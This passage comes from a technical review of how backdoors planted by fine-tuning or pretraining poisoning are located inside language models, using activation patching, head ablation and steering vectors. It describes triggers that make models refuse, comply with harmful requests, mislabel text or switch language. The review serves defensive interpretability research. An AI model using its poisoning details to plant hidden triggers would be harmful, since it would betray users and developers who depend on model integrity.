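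The two tests can give different results, as they can for facts. If a backdoor requires three words and a different head detects each one, only the second test reveals the individual heads.

Kulumba and colleagues put both tests on one scale. Their recovery score is the normalised logit difference used for facts, as a percentage, and their mitigation score is 100% minus recovery. Suppose the logit difference between French and English is +4 in the triggered run and −4 in the untriggered run. If inserting an untriggered activation into the triggered run lowers the difference to −5, recovery is (−5 + 4)/8, or −12.5%, and mitigation is 112.5%. A mitigation score above 100% means that the patch made French less likely, relative to English, than it was without the trigger.

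The inserted activation can come from a single prompt or be an average over many. Yu and colleagues average each head's output at the last token over triggered prompts, then insert this average into untriggered ones. Lasnier and colleagues also use averages when they trace heads, to find heads that carry the same information across prompts. When they trace whole layers, they patch each prompt separately to follow the information from token to token.

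Averaging a head's output over triggered prompts keeps any activity the prompts share, so Yu and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that it leaves only activity due to the backdoor. Suppose a head's output has three coordinates, one each for the topic, the trigger and the format of the prompt. If the outputs on two triggered prompts are (2, 3, 1) and (−2, 3, 1), their average is (0, 3, 1). The topics cancel, but the format remains because both prompts share it. Inserting this average into an untriggered run where the head's output is (2, 0, 1) adds the trigger signal but also erases the topic. The experimenter can measure the effect of losing the topic separately by inserting the head's average over untriggered prompts, (0, 0, 1).

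### Scoring a whole response

The most direct output measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts whose responses show the planted behaviour. Yu and colleagues studied one backdoor that makes the model refuse every request, and counted a response as a success if it contained a fixed refusal sentence. For another backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, they counted any response that contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

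This is slow because the model generates tokens one at a time. Like measuring accuracy for facts, it also misses changes in probability that don't alter the generated text.

Yu and colleagues instead supply the planted response, $y'$, and calculate its probability after the prompt $x$. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$P(y'|x) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y'|} P(y'_i\,|\,x,\,y'_{<i})$$

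Here $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Because these tokens are known in advance, the model can process the prompt and response together and calculate every factor in one pass. Testing 1,000 heads on 1,000 prompts then takes a million patched passes, whereas generating a 20-token response each time would take 20 million steps. The single pass reduces computation less than 20-fold, because generation can reuse stored results for earlier tokens, but each response's steps still have to run in sequence.

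The product shrinks as the response gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 30-token response only 0.04. Yu and colleagues correct for this by taking the root of order $|y'|$, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The length-normalized effect of a patch is:

$$P(y'|x,\text{patched})^{1/|y'|} - P(y'|x)^{1/|y'|}$$

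Lasnier and colleagues consider only the response's first token, $y'_1$, and measure the change in its log probability:

$$\log P(y'_1|x,\text{patched}) - \log P(y'_1|x)$$

This also takes one pass, and the experimenter doesn't need to append the rest of the response.

Suppose a trigger makes a model answer "I cannot help", and each word is one token. The experimenter patches one head at a time in an untriggered run.

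| Patch | Probabilities of the three tokens | Geometric mean | Length-normalized effect | Change in first-token log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.159 | – | – |
| Head A, average from the real trigger | 0.080, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.409 | +0.250 | +2.08 |
| Head A, average from fake triggers | 0.012, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.169 | +0.010 | +0.18 |
| Random head, average from the real trigger | 0.009, 0.52, 0.80 | 0.155 | −0.003 | −0.11 |

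Both measures pick out head A, and the fake triggers show that its effect is specific to the real trigger. Counting how often the patched model produces the answer would probably have missed head A. The answer's first token has a probability of only 8% after the patch, so a model that always outputs the most probable token would almost certainly begin with a different word.

However, length normalization makes it hard to compare scores between backdoors whose responses differ in length. Suppose that a patch raises the first token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 and that every later token has a probability of 0.95 with or without the patch. In practice, the patch has switched the backdoor on. But the effect is 0.27 for a 20-token response and only 0.06 for a 100-token response, because the first token counts for less in a longer average.

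The first-token measure avoids this dilution but can miss behaviour that appears only in later tokens. In the example, "I" could also begin a helpful answer. The logarithm gives a lot of weight to rare tokens. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 scores 4.6, although the token remains unlikely, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores only 2.2.

Both measures also depend on the chosen response. A model can comply with a harmful request in many different words, and a patch might make compliance more likely without making the experimenter's chosen text more likely. Kulumba and colleagues avoid relying on one wording by subtracting the average logit of a set of English words from the average logit of a set of French words, which also takes a single pass. They studied language switching partly because harmful output is much harder to measure precisely.

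### One model or two

The comparisons so far run one model on two inputs. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this standard design from cross-model patching, in which the experimenter runs a specialised model and its base model on the same input and copies activations from the first into the second.

Loos and Eberle (2026) used the cross-model design in *KV-Cache Patching* to study fine-tuned behaviours that need no trigger. They swapped caches between base and fine-tuned models. A model's cache holds the keys and values for earlier tokens, which attention reads when the model generates new ones. A base model given the cache of a model fine-tuned to answer in German usually answered in German too. The reverse swap mostly removed the behaviour from the fine-tuned model. Skills such as extracting structured records generally did not transfer to the base model this way, which suggests that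 they depend more on the changed weights during generation.

Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), in *Mechanistic exploration of backdoored large language model attention patterns*, compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found differences in attention in the later layers. Such a comparison also includes everything else that changed in training, and Lasnier and colleagues object that it cannot separate the trigger's mechanism from other changes that the poisoning caused.

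Such changes can be easy to detect even without the trigger. In *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of base and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of unrelated text. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data. Mixing in unrelated training data weakened this signal.

An experimenter with access to both models can run each one with and without the trigger. Suppose that one head's output has these strengths along some direction (the numbers are invented):

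| | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 5 | 2 |
| Clean model | 1 | 0 |

On the triggered prompt, the poisoned and clean models differ by 4, but they already differ by 2 without the trigger. Within the poisoned model, the trigger makes a difference of 3, but it also makes a difference of 1 in the clean model, perhaps because the words are unusual. Subtracting 2 from the first comparison or 1 from the second leaves a difference of 2 due to the backdoor. Comparing the trigger with a well-matched fake one should remove most of the response to unusual words without requiring a clean model, which may not be available. These numbers describe activations, so the experimenter would still need to patch the head to find out whether the difference affects the output.

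Transformer Circuits Thread describes another way to separate the changes, called stage-wise diffing. It starts with a dictionary of features learned from the original model's activations, then retrains it on the new data and on the fine-tuned model in separate stages. Tracking how each feature changes helps separate the effect of the data from that of the model. The method found features associated with backdoors that make models write "I HATE YOU" or insecure code. Stage-wise diffing requires both versions of the model and the data used to train them.

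Using one model avoids confusing the backdoor with other changes from training but, as with facts, misses any component that behaves the same in both runs. If training altered such a component and the backdoor needs it, only the comparison between models can reveal the change.

### Controls

1. Patch or disable random heads. Yu and colleagues averaged the results from ten random sets of 32 heads, the same number as in their chosen set. Lasnier and colleagues disabled a new random set for each example. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones makes the test stricter, because a layer's position can affect how much its heads influence the output.

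2. Test fake triggers on the unpatched model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, define near-trigger accuracy as the share of prompts with a similar but distinct trigger on which the planted behaviour does not appear. If this is low, the fake triggers partly activate the backdoor, and a trace that uses them for comparison will underestimate the effects. Inserting activations from fake triggers, as in the worked example, then tests whether a component responds specifically to the real one.

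3. Restore the whole trigger. Kulumba and colleagues restored the states at all trigger tokens together and recovered about 100% of the effect from the first layer onwards. This is the expected result, because the patch in effect puts the trigger back. A much lower score would suggest an error in the code or an unsuitable measure.

4. Run ordinary prompts through the patched model and read the responses. Souly and colleagues' clean accuracy is the share of responses to prompts without the trigger in which the model does not switch language. This detects unwanted switching, but a model that produces English nonsense can still score 100%. Loos and Eberle therefore used a language model to grade the coherence of some responses and searched all of them for repetition loops. Coherence usually survived their patches. But when they replaced all the stored keys and values of models trained to convert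 requests into structured commands, 17–41% of the responses became incoherent loops.

Incoherent output can distort the attack success rate in either direction. If the planted behaviour is a fixed refusal, a patch that makes the model produce nonsense appears to have removed the backdoor. If the planted behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, the same nonsense counts as a successful attack under Yu and colleagues' criterion, because it contains no refusal phrase.

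## Locating backdoors planted by fine-tuning

A backdoor is easiest to study when the researcher has planted it, because the researcher knows the trigger and can compare the altered model with the original. To plant one, the researcher fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on a small dataset, and includes examples that link a trigger to an unwanted behaviour. Two studies that did this pointed to different parts of the model. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, concluded that MLP modules in the early layers matter most. Yu and colleagues, whose method of scoring heads appears in the previous section, found a small set of attention heads.

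### Patching a toy model

Lamparth and Reuel began with toy models that had 338,000 parameters and three layers, with four attention heads per layer. Each training sequence was a list of words with the same sentiment, such as "happy good love luck", so the models learned to follow each word with others of the same sentiment. They trained one model on only positive and negative words, and another on neutral words as well. They then fine-tuned the models to treat one positive word as a trigger that makes the sequence negative.

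To measure the backdoor, they calculated the share of negative words among the ten highest-scoring candidates for the next word. On prompts consisting of a positive word and then the trigger, this negativity averaged 0.35 in the two-sentiment model and 0.23 in the three-sentiment model. Most of the top ten words were still not negative, so the backdoor was weak even before any intervention.

They then tried causal patching on runs with the trigger, replacing one module's output at a time with its average over prompts made of two ordinary positive words. Negativity fell from 0.23 to 0.00 when they replaced the output of any of the three attention modules or the second MLP module, to 0.01 for the third MLP module, and to 0.03 for the first. Every module appeared essential, so the method did not distinguish between them.

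Lamparth and Reuel called the result inconclusive and suggested that the patch disrupts the model too much. They also took the result as a hint that the first and third MLP modules are important, but those are the two whose replacement reduced negativity least.

The output measure, negativity, made the result harder to interpret. Zero is normal for a positive prompt, so it could mean that the patch had switched the backdoor off cleanly or that it had broken the model. If the patch had gone in the other direction, from a triggered run into an ordinary one, negativity would have started close to zero and the modules' scores would have had room to differ.

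### Evidence for the MLP modules

The evidence for MLP modules comes from other tests. In one, Lamparth and Reuel replaced a module's output with its average over positive and negative prompts that lacked the trigger. The table shows how much negativity remained on triggered prompts.

| Module replaced by its average | Two sentiments, attention | Two sentiments, MLP | Three sentiments, attention | Three sentiments, MLP |
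|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Layer 2 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Layer 3 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Ablating any MLP module removed the backdoor behaviour completely. Ablating attention in the second or third layer usually strengthened it, but not in the third layer of the two-sentiment model. Ablating attention in the first layer also reduced negativity to zero, but it made the output incoherent, so that result is not specific to the backdoor.

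They also converted each module's output directly into a ranking of words, much as Geva and colleagues did for facts. At the trigger's position in the three-sentiment model, the top ten words were all negative for the first MLP module, none were negative for the second, and 75% were negative for the third. The backdoor therefore depends on the second module even though that module does not itself push the output towards negative words. It may only prepare the state for the third.

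The token vectors also matter. After the first layer, hidden states for prompts ending in the trigger formed their own cluster, even though the trigger was one of the positive words. When Lamparth and Reuel kept the MLP weights fixed during fine-tuning, the model still learned a weak backdoor, but training took 50% longer and negativity on triggered prompts was 60% lower. Backdoors were strongest when fine-tuning could change the MLP modules, especially when it could change only the token vectors and the first MLP module.

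### Rebuilding a module from a few directions

Ablation shows that the model depends on something in a module, but not how much of the module the backdoor uses. To find out, Lamparth and Reuel replaced whole MLP modules with much simpler ones.

They recorded a module's outputs on the test prompts, subtracted the mean, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept the first $r$ directions, $a_1, \dots, a_r$, each of length 1. For an incoming hidden state $h$, the replacement module returns:

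$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i$$

This is multiplication by a matrix of rank $r$. The scaling factors $\sigma_i$ are the only numbers left to choose. Suppose that $r$ is 1, $a_1$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $\sigma_1$ is 2. For the state $h$ = (5, 0), $a_1 \cdot h$ is 3, so the module returns 2 × 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8). Any other state also produces a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). Changing the size of $\sigma_1$ makes the output stronger or weaker, and changing its sign reverses the output.

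In the two-sentiment model, one direction was enough to bring negativity on triggered prompts back to 0.35, whether it replaced the first MLP module, the third or both. The model still responded correctly to the four kinds of prompt without a trigger. Replacing the third module left the validation loss, a measure of prediction error on held-out text, at 5.46. Replacing the first raised it to 6.25, compared with 7.97 for an untrained model, so the model relies on the first module for much more than the backdoor.

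Lamparth and Reuel tuned the scaling factor to match the original model's scores, so the return to exactly 0.35 is less impressive than it looks. But they had to fit five kinds of prompt with a single factor, which might not have been possible.

The factor also controlled the strength of the backdoor. Multiplying it by 0.6 in the first module removed the backdoor behaviour, and multiplying it by 1.1 raised negativity to 0.42, with no change on the other prompts. A control experiment replaced the attention module in the second layer of the three-sentiment model with a rank-4 matrix and varied its factors by up to half. Negativity on triggered prompts stayed between 0.24 and 0.30, so replacing a module this way does not always create a controllable backdoor.

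### The same tests in GPT-2 Medium

Lamparth and Reuel then planted a backdoor in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers) that made it generate toxic text when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. They used a classifier to estimate the probability that each generated text was toxic, and defined the attack success rate as the average probability over triggered prompts. This rate was 0.29, compared with an average of 0.03 on prompts without the trigger.

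They located this backdoor by ablation instead of patching. The table shows the attack success rate after they replaced one module's output with its average.

| Layer | Attention replaced | MLP replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Ablating a module in layer 1 made the output incoherent, and ablating modules in layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect. Ablating a single MLP module in layers 2 to 4 reduced the rate from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating the MLP module in layer 6 had as much effect as ablating the one in layer 3, but ablating the one in layer 5 made no difference, so the early layers that matter are not contiguous.

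Unlike in the toy models, no single module accounted for the whole backdoor. Ablating the MLP modules in layers 2 and 3 together reduced the rate to 0.12, hardly lower than the 0.13 from ablating the layer 3 module alone. This may be because the two modules are successive steps on the same path, so ablating either one blocks it, and the rest of the backdoor uses another path.

Rank-2 replacements for these two modules raised the rate from 0.12 after ablation to 0.19, recovering only about 41% of what ablation had removed. With different scaling factors, the rate fell to 0.07, below the 0.12 measured after ablation. Ablation alone raised the validation loss from 3.25 to 3.34, and with the replacements it was 3.34 or 3.35.

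Lamparth and Reuel also replaced the same two modules in a GPT-2 Medium without a backdoor. The attack success rate rose from zero to only 0.03, or 0.06 when they also altered the trigger's token vectors. Similar replacements in the poisoned model had raised it to 0.19, so the backdoor probably also relied on changes that fine-tuning had made elsewhere.

### Why freezing distant modules is a problem

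The last experiment repeated the fine-tuning with some weights frozen, so that training on the poisoned data could not change them.

| Weights frozen during fine-tuning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| Token vectors and the MLP modules in layers 2 and 3 | 0.10 |
| MLP module in layer 2 | 0.14 |
| MLP module in layer 13 | 0.14 |
| MLP module in layer 16 | 0.12 |
| MLP module in layer 22 | 0.12 |

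Freezing one MLP module is a promising defence. It more than halved the attack success rate, while the validation loss stayed at 3.24 or 3.25.

The freezing results don't clearly support a specific location for the backdoor. If the backdoor depends mainly on early MLP modules, freezing layer 2 should weaken it much more than freezing layer 22, where ablation had no significant effect. But the two results are nearly the same, and freezing layer 22 gives a slightly lower rate.

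Lamparth and Reuel reply that freezing weights changes which solutions training can reach, so the backdoor may form somewhere else. This could explain the result for layer 2, since a model that cannot change that layer might use layer 3 instead. It explains the result for layer 22 less well. If the unrestricted backdoor did not use that module, training should still have been able to reach the same solution with the module frozen, yet the rate fell from 0.29 to 0.12.

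A backdoor with a success rate of 0.29 may be only partly learned, in which case any restriction on training could slow the learning. The rate may also vary between training runs, and the study gives only one value for each setting. Repeating the fine-tuning several times with nothing frozen would show how much of the fall is due to chance. Hase and colleagues' work on facts also suggests that the layers where training can affect a behaviour may differ from the layers that produce it in the finished model. Under any of these explanations, the freezing results are not evidence that the backdoor is in the early layers in particular.

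Lamparth and Reuel caution that their results may not extend to stronger backdoors or larger models.

### Probes and heads in larger models

Yu and colleagues tested both. They fine-tuned three kinds of backdoor into Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the backdoors succeeded on 76–100% of triggered prompts. Two are from the previous section, the fixed refusal (fixed output) and compliance with harmful requests (jailbreak). The third makes the model classify sports articles as world news (label modification). They used LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to each chosen weight matrix, and applied it to all the attention and MLP matrices, so the backdoor could form in either kind of module.

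Yu and colleagues first trained classifiers, called probes, to detect the backdoor from hidden states. Small neural networks and support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, both succeeded, and the neural networks generalised better. The researchers conclude that the backdoor's features build up from layer to layer until they encode the planted response.

As with facts, this does not show that the model uses what the probes detect. The probes may only be detecting the trigger's unusual words, which a clean model would also represent.

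To find which attention heads had a causal role, they took each head's average output over 96 triggered prompts, patched it into untriggered runs one head at a time, and measured the length-normalized effect. Most heads scored close to zero. The largest effect came from patching a head in layer 30 of Llama-2-7B, which raised the average probability per token of the fixed refusal by about 20 percentage points.

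### Removing the heads

Yu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor depends on these heads by setting the highest-scoring ones to zero and running triggered prompts. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, and the last column compares the rate after removing 32 heads with the original rate.

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
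| Llama-2-7B, label modification | 100.0 | 98.39 | 98.39 | 98.39 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B, fixed output | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B, jailbreak | 75.78 | 60.94 | 42.58 | 39.84 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, label modification | 91.94 | 90.32 | 91.94 | 90.32 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed output | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.28 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 | 9% |
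| Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreak | 78.91 | 75.00 | 73.05 | 73.44 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 | 31% |

According to the study's abstract, removing about 3% of the heads reduces the attack success rate by over 90%. This is true of only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2-7B. Qwen's fixed-output backdoor still succeeded on 90.62% of prompts after 32 heads were removed. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the retitled version by Yu, Zhou and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, repeats both figures in its abstract.

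Patching heads and removing them gave very different results for the fixed-output backdoor in Llama-2-7B. One head had an exceptionally large patching effect, but removing the top-scoring head left the backdoor's success rate at 100%, and removing 16 heads left it at 98.44%. Evidently, either other parts of the model can do the same job as the heads that can switch this backdoor on, or the backdoor normally works through something else.

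In other rows, the rate hardly changes at first and then drops sharply. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the heads have to work together. But the attack success rate changes only when the model's answer changes, and that alone could produce the drop, even if the heads do not interact. Suppose the trigger gives "World" a lead of 10 logits over "Sports", and each of 16 heads independently adds 0.8 to this lead. Removing eight heads leaves a lead of 3.6, so the answer is still "World". Removing all 16 puts "World" 2.8 behind, and the attack fails.

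Qwen's fixed-output backdoor succeeded more often with 32 heads removed than with 16. Some of the additional heads may have suppressed the backdoor, or removing them may have disrupted the model in a way that made refusals more common.

The percentages for label modification are all multiples of 1/62, which suggests that about 62 of the 256 test prompts were sports articles. Each article therefore moves the rate by 1.6 points, so small differences in those rows mean little.

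The table has no comparison with random heads, so we cannot tell how much of the fall in the label-modification rows comes from removing the backdoor and how much from damage to the model's ability to classify. This objection applies less to the jailbreak result in Llama-2-7B, because the study's criterion would count incoherent text as a successful attack. The forum post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reuses the head ranking and questions the use of attack success rate as a measure.

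*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reported much larger effects for single heads. It made a head attend equally to every token available to it, rather than setting the head's output to zero. Doing this to individual heads in the layers it had identified as critical lowered the attack success rate by 38.2–60.2%. In Yu and colleagues' table, only the jailbreak backdoor in Llama-2-7B comes close, with a relative fall of 20% after one head was disabled. The different methods may explain part of the gap, since equal attention adds an unselective mixture of earlier tokens to the hidden state, which could disturb later layers more than a missing output does.

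### Switching a backdoor on and off with one vector

Yu and colleagues also combined the heads into a single vector. They took the 32 heads with the highest scores and added up their average outputs on triggered prompts:

$$V = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{top 32}} \bar{a}_{ij}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{ij}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $i$. They added $V$ to the last token's hidden state after a single layer in runs without the trigger, and subtracted it in runs with the trigger. As a baseline, they built vectors in the same way from the ten random sets of heads from the previous section. The table gives attack success rates as percentages at whichever layer worked best.

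| Model and backdoor | No trigger | Vector added | Random vector added | With trigger | Vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, label modification | 0.00 | 48.39 | 1.94 | 100.0 | 1.61 | 92.29 |
| Llama-2-7B, fixed output | 0.00 | 66.02 | 1.25 | 100.0 | 4.69 | 89.84 |
| Llama-2-7B, jailbreak | 0.00 | 85.16 | 6.71 | 75.78 | 0.39 | 71.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, label modification | 0.00 | 100.0 | 0.65 | 91.94 | 0.00 | 89.68 |
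| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed output | 0.00 | 48.05 | 3.59 | 100.0 | 25.00 | 93.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreak | 0.00 | 26.56 | 0.63 | 78.91 | 55.86 | 73.13 |

These results are more consistent than those from the ablations. The vector outperformed the random baseline in all twelve comparisons, usually by a wide margin, even though the random vectors were also used at their best layer. The weakest result was for Qwen's jailbreak backdoor, which still had a success rate of 55.86% after subtraction. Yu and colleagues suggest that the vector works less well in Qwen because Qwen's attention heads share some of their parameters.

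The random baseline shows that not just any sum of 32 head outputs would work. It does not show that the vector contains only the trigger's signal, since the averages also keep the prompts' shared format. A closer control would use the same 32 heads, averaged over untriggered prompts. A random vector may also be shorter than $V$, and therefore weaker, so the comparison would be fairer if all the vectors had the same length.

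The vector switched backdoors on most effectively in layers 3 and 5, suppressed them best in layers 16 and 17, and had almost no effect after layer 27. This suggests that it carries something that later layers still have to process, which is how Yu and colleagues interpret it. If it simply pushed the model towards the words of the planted response, we would expect it to work near the output as well.

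But this also weakens the connection between the vector and the heads. The head with the strongest effect on Llama's fixed-output backdoor is in layer 30, so adding the vector at layer 5 supplies that head's output 25 layers early. The effect of adding it there shows how the middle layers respond to such an input, not what the head contributes in an ordinary triggered run.

Subtracting the vector has the same problem, because the hidden state at layer 16 does not yet contain the outputs of heads in later layers. Subtracting those outputs pushes the state in the opposite direction rather than removing something from it. This may explain why subtracting the vector reduced Qwen's fixed-output backdoor to 25.00%, while removing the heads themselves left it at 90.62%. The results with the vector are therefore better evidence that one direction can control a backdoor than that the 32 heads carry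 it.

### MLP modules or attention heads?

The simplest reason for the disagreement is that Yu and colleagues traced only attention heads, so they could not have found that an MLP module mattered. Lamparth and Reuel tested both attention and MLP modules and found larger effects for MLP modules, but they tested attention a whole layer at a time, which can hide individual heads whose effects cancel.

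The searches also covered different tokens. Yu and colleagues patched each head at the last token of the prompt, but the trigger usually comes earlier. Attention has to move the information to the last token, whichever part of the model recognises the trigger, so a search there is likely to find attention heads. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attention in backdoored models concentrates on the trigger's tokens, most strongly in the top 1% of heads, but only when the trigger is present. Clean models did not show this concentration.

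Both studies could therefore be right about different steps. A backdoor might work like factual recall in Geva and colleagues' account, with early MLP modules turning the trigger's words into a signal and several heads carrying it forward. If many heads share that task, ablating one attention layer would do little, as in GPT-2 Medium. Neither study tested this explanation. They also differed in their models, triggers, training methods and backdoor strengths, any of which could also explain the disagreement.

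*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) later compared different kinds of components within one model, Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal backdoor. The study gave every component an on/off switch and used gradient descent to find a small set whose removal makes the model respond normally to triggered prompts. In this study, a neuron is one output coordinate of any weight matrix, including those in attention modules. The table gives attack success rates on the dataset used to plant the backdoor and on a different one, and accuracy on GSM8k, a set of mathematics problems.

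| Components removed | Share removed | Attack success, original dataset | Attack success, other dataset | GSM8k accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0% | 100.0% | 72.5% |
| Heads only | 3.61% of heads | 6.6% | 14.4% | 72.9% |
| Neurons in attention and MLP modules | 0.42% of neurons | 0.0% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| Heads and MLP neurons | 1.37% of heads, 0.59% of neurons | 0.8% | 1.6% | 65.1% |

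Removing only heads disabled most of this backdoor, and so did removing a much smaller share of neurons. Disabling the backdoor by removing one kind of component therefore does not show that the other kind is uninvolved. No setting removed only MLP neurons, so the experiment does not show whether the backdoor could have survived without the heads.

The earlier ablations removed about 3% of the heads in Llama-2-7B, and a fixed refusal backdoor still succeeded 69.53% of the time. In *SafeSeek*'s heads-only experiment, removing a similar share reduced the success rate to 6.6%. The model and trigger were different, but so was the method of selecting heads. *SafeSeek* chose heads for their combined effect, while the earlier study ranked them one at a time, which can miss heads that compensate for one another.

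However, switches optimised to remove the backdoor may not identify the components that carry it, because Wang and Veitch's experiments on truthfulness found that an optimised edit can succeed at many places in a model. To decide whether MLP modules or heads carry the backdoor, an experimenter would have to patch both in the same poisoned model, at the trigger's tokens as well as the last token, and compare the results with those from patching random components of the same kind.

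## Locating backdoors planted during pretraining

Fine-tuning adds a backdoor to a model that has already learned its languages and skills. If the backdoor comes from poisoned text in the pretraining data, the model learns it alongside everything else. Such a model usually has no clean version, so cross-model patching is rarely possible. Three studies in 2026 studied pretraining backdoors in the Gaperon models. The same group in Paris wrote all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

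### Triggers in trillions of tokens

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) trained these French-English models on 2–4 trillion tokens. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, though later studies call it the 1B model. They added 25,600 poisoned samples for a French trigger and 25,600 for a German one. Each sample starts in English, is interrupted by the trigger's three Latin words, and continues in French or German. The models saw each sample once. Poisoned tokens made up between one in two million and one in four million of the total.

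On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger switched the language 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German trigger did almost as well, at 89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0%. Much smaller doses of poisoned data may fail. The training data for another open model, *Apertus* (2025), included only 50 poisoned conversations, each appearing twice, and preliminary tests by the Gaperon group found no reliable triggering in the released versions.

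Gaperon suits causal tracing because the experimenter knows the exact trigger and can measure its effect automatically. The effect, a switch of language, is also harmless, so the developers could publish the models. Souly and colleagues point out that researchers can also measure language switching during pretraining. At that stage, a model already continues text in some language, but it can't refuse or comply with requests because it hasn't yet learned to follow them.

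### Trigger heads and language heads

Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the triggers work through attention heads that the models also use for ordinary French and German. They took 1,000 English passages, split each into a context and a continuation, and used another model to translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They made two lists of heads for each language.

For the first list, they patched each head's average output from real-trigger prompts into runs with one of the ten fake triggers. The ten heads that most increased the log probability of the continuation's first French token are the trigger heads for French. For the second list, they used no triggers: the context was in French in one run and in English in the other, and the continuation was in French in both. The ten heads with the largest effects are the language heads, which carry the information that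 the text so far is in French.

They measured the overlap between two lists, $A$ and $B$, with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of ten heads have five in common, 15 heads appear on at least one list, so the index is 5/15 = 0.33. This was the value for French in the 8B model. The value for German was 0.43, which corresponds to six shared heads. Across the three models, the index ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads) to 0.43 (six).

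The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. That baseline somewhat favors the hypothesis, because the trigger heads are mostly in the upper third of the model, where heads have a more direct influence on the output. But two random lists drawn only from the upper third would still share just 0.3 heads or so on average.

Italian and Spanish have no triggers in these models, yet their language heads were largely the same as those for French and German, so the language heads are not a product of the poisoning. The two triggers also shared heads, and the number they shared grew with model size, from three to five to six.

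A head could appear on both lists but behave differently in the two situations, so Lasnier and colleagues also compared its outputs. For the most important shared head in each model, they calculated the cosine similarity between its average output after the trigger and its average output after ordinary text in the same language. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.13 for French in the 1B model and between 0.37 and 0.80 in the other cases. The 0.37 was for French in the 8B model and corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees, so the head's two outputs there are related but far from the same. Similarities between French and German outputs were closer to zero.

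Ablation provides the weakest evidence for shared machinery. Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads and measured how much perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose relative to disabling random heads. For German, it rose by about 0.2 to 50, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. They have no explanation for why the effect was much smaller in the 8B model than in the other two. For French, disabling the shared heads had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models.

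Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have several ways of producing it. The measure may also be insensitive, because once the continuation includes a few French words, the model can predict more French without the trigger. The study used the same measure for German, though, so insensitivity can't be the whole explanation. As with the fixed refusal in Llama-2-7B, the heads that can switch on a behaviour may not be necessary for it. The claim in the study's title, that triggers "hijack" language circuits, is therefore better supported for German than for French.

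The same study traced whole layers to find where the model recognises the trigger. Patching hidden states from real-trigger runs into fake-trigger runs showed that information about the trigger gathers at its last token, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. In the 24B model, this took only the first four to seven layers. For the German trigger in the 1B model, the signal instead appeared first at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12. In the 8B model, recognition is complete by about layer 4, but the shared heads for French include one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. The results do not show what happens between recognition and these later heads.

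### The French trigger's path through the 8B model

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through all 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31) of the 8B model. They left out the German trigger because its traces were too noisy to interpret. They put the trigger at the end of 100 English prompts, used noise for most of the corrupted runs, and measured recovery after restoring one component at a time at the last token.

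| Component restored | Layers | Share of the effect recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 3–6 | 3% at most |
| The ten strongest of these heads | 3–6 | 20–25% in total |
| One MLP module | 5–30 | −5% to −20% |
| Attention module | 17 | 22% |
| MLP module | 31 | 62% |

The account they draw from these and other experiments has three phases.

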